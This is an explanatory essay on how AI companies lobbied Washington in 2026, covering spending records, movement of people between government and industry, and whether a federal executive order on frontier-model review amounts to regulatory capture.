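In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia follows a definition in tax law and the two labs follow the one in lobbying law.

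Older technology companies often spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta reported $5.9 million for the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The labs are catching up quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

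These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was roughly $16 billion, so it spent about two cents of every $100 on federal lobbying.

OpenAI's lobbying filing includes cyber assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. That protection would make it easier for labs to warn each other about distillation. Anthropic's filing includes export controls and the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". The filings list subjects but not the companies' positions on them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that lobbying spending alone does not show that a company changed a decision.

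Research on American lobbying supports that caution. For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because wealthy groups often opposed each other and partly because most policies are hard to change. Lobbying totals also leave out much of what mattered in May 2026. A former adviser's phone call to the president, for example, may not appear in any filing.

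Companies and their leaders can also spend money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation have had more to spend, but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated their advantage when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

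### People who change sides

Specialists in AI security move between government and industry in both directions.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | OpenAI's board, 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Sean Cooksey | Counsel to Vice President Vance | Lobbying firm BGR |
| Doc McConnell | CISA official | Finite State, a security company |
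| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI, then at a non-profit he founded | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | The president's science adviser, 2025 |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, 2025 |

Some officials with a role in AI security decisions used to work for AI companies or their investors. Kratsios worked for Scale, CAISI's testing partner, and the NSA's director must consult him about covered frontier models. Kupor, who now leads the Force's committee on critical infrastructure, came from a firm that invests in AI companies.

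A person's move between these organisations does not prove favouritism. The government needed someone like Christiano, who had helped develop a widely used method of training language models, to judge whether a lab's tests made sense. After leaving CISA, McConnell criticised the order because he thought classified tests and nondisclosure rules would keep new models from defenders.

Contacts clearly have commercial value. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for access. The study covers lobbyists in Congress, so the value of a former NSA director's contacts could be higher or lower.

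### Is this regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it should control, though people often use the phrase for any policy that a company likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Capture happens when an industry's deliberate actions repeatedly or consistently turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

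It is hardest to establish whether Order 14409 serves the public interest. A 90-day review would give testers more time to find dangers, but it would also keep the model from people who could use it to fix flaws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI has the resources to review so many. Some people outside the companies also opposed mandatory licences. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the attempt to avoid them and feared that officials could use reviews to punish companies for political reasons.

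The order's history shows industry influence, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The policy moved in the industry's favour when 90 days became 30, and some companies had worked for that result. But nobody can show that the change moved policy away from the public interest without agreement that 90 days was better for the public. One order also cannot establish a repeated pattern. Critics could add that three labs commented on the draft framework, which the public has never seen, and that the Accord lets companies police themselves. However, the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and banned its products from Pentagon systems.

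A different kind of capture may be more likely. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks the order's process for choosing trusted partners could allow capture. Labs that take part early may be able to shape the network of partners and build credibility with security agencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A&O Shearman adds that labs may feel obliged to take part because refusing could damage their reputation or attract scrutiny. OpenAI can staff a 30-day review far more easily than a small developer can.

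### What studies of AI policy have found

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They also reviewed earlier research on how industries influence regulators. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
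|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen people cannot represent the whole field, and the study covers American policy before Trump's second term. Even so, its most common answer fits the order of events in 2026. Anthropic put AI hacking at the top of the White House's agenda by describing one model, months before any official had an established way to test such claims.

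In a 2025 article in *Policy and Society*, Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh argue that large technology companies can affect how officials define a problem, which solutions they consider and whether the politics favour action. Most interest groups strongly influence only one or two of these. The researchers explain how companies could gain so much influence, but they do not measure how far companies changed any particular rule. Measuring that would require drafts, dated company requests and meeting records, and governments seldom release all of these.

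### The case for listening to companies

Companies reply that officials have to rely on them because most of the expertise is in industry. CAISI's $10 million budget would not pay for many of the specialists a frontier lab employs, and no agency can study an unreleased model until its developer provides it. Officials who refused to consult labs would probably write rules that were easy to evade or impossible to follow.

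This argument strongly supports consultation but only weakly supports doing it in private. In NIST's public comment process, critics can at least respond to a company's requests. The White House showed the draft order to selected companies two days before the planned ceremony, and the public saw it only because it leaked. Independent testers can also make officials less dependent on a lab's account of its own model, as UK AISI did when it tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network.

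Companies also lose policy fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies and investors had supported the ban. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban, another sign that AI companies do not lobby as a single group. Illinois later required the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits.

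Some labs ask for stricter rules. Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was seeking state AI regulation with the White House's permission, even though an earlier executive order had threatened states that passed unwelcome AI laws. Anthropic wants Congress to give the government a clear legal process for blocking unsafe models, and it backed California's SB 53 before the bill passed. Such requests may be sincere, but they can also benefit large labs, which can afford compliance costs that start-ups cannot.

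A company's public position can differ from what it asks for in private. In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license powerful AI models. The next month, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act.
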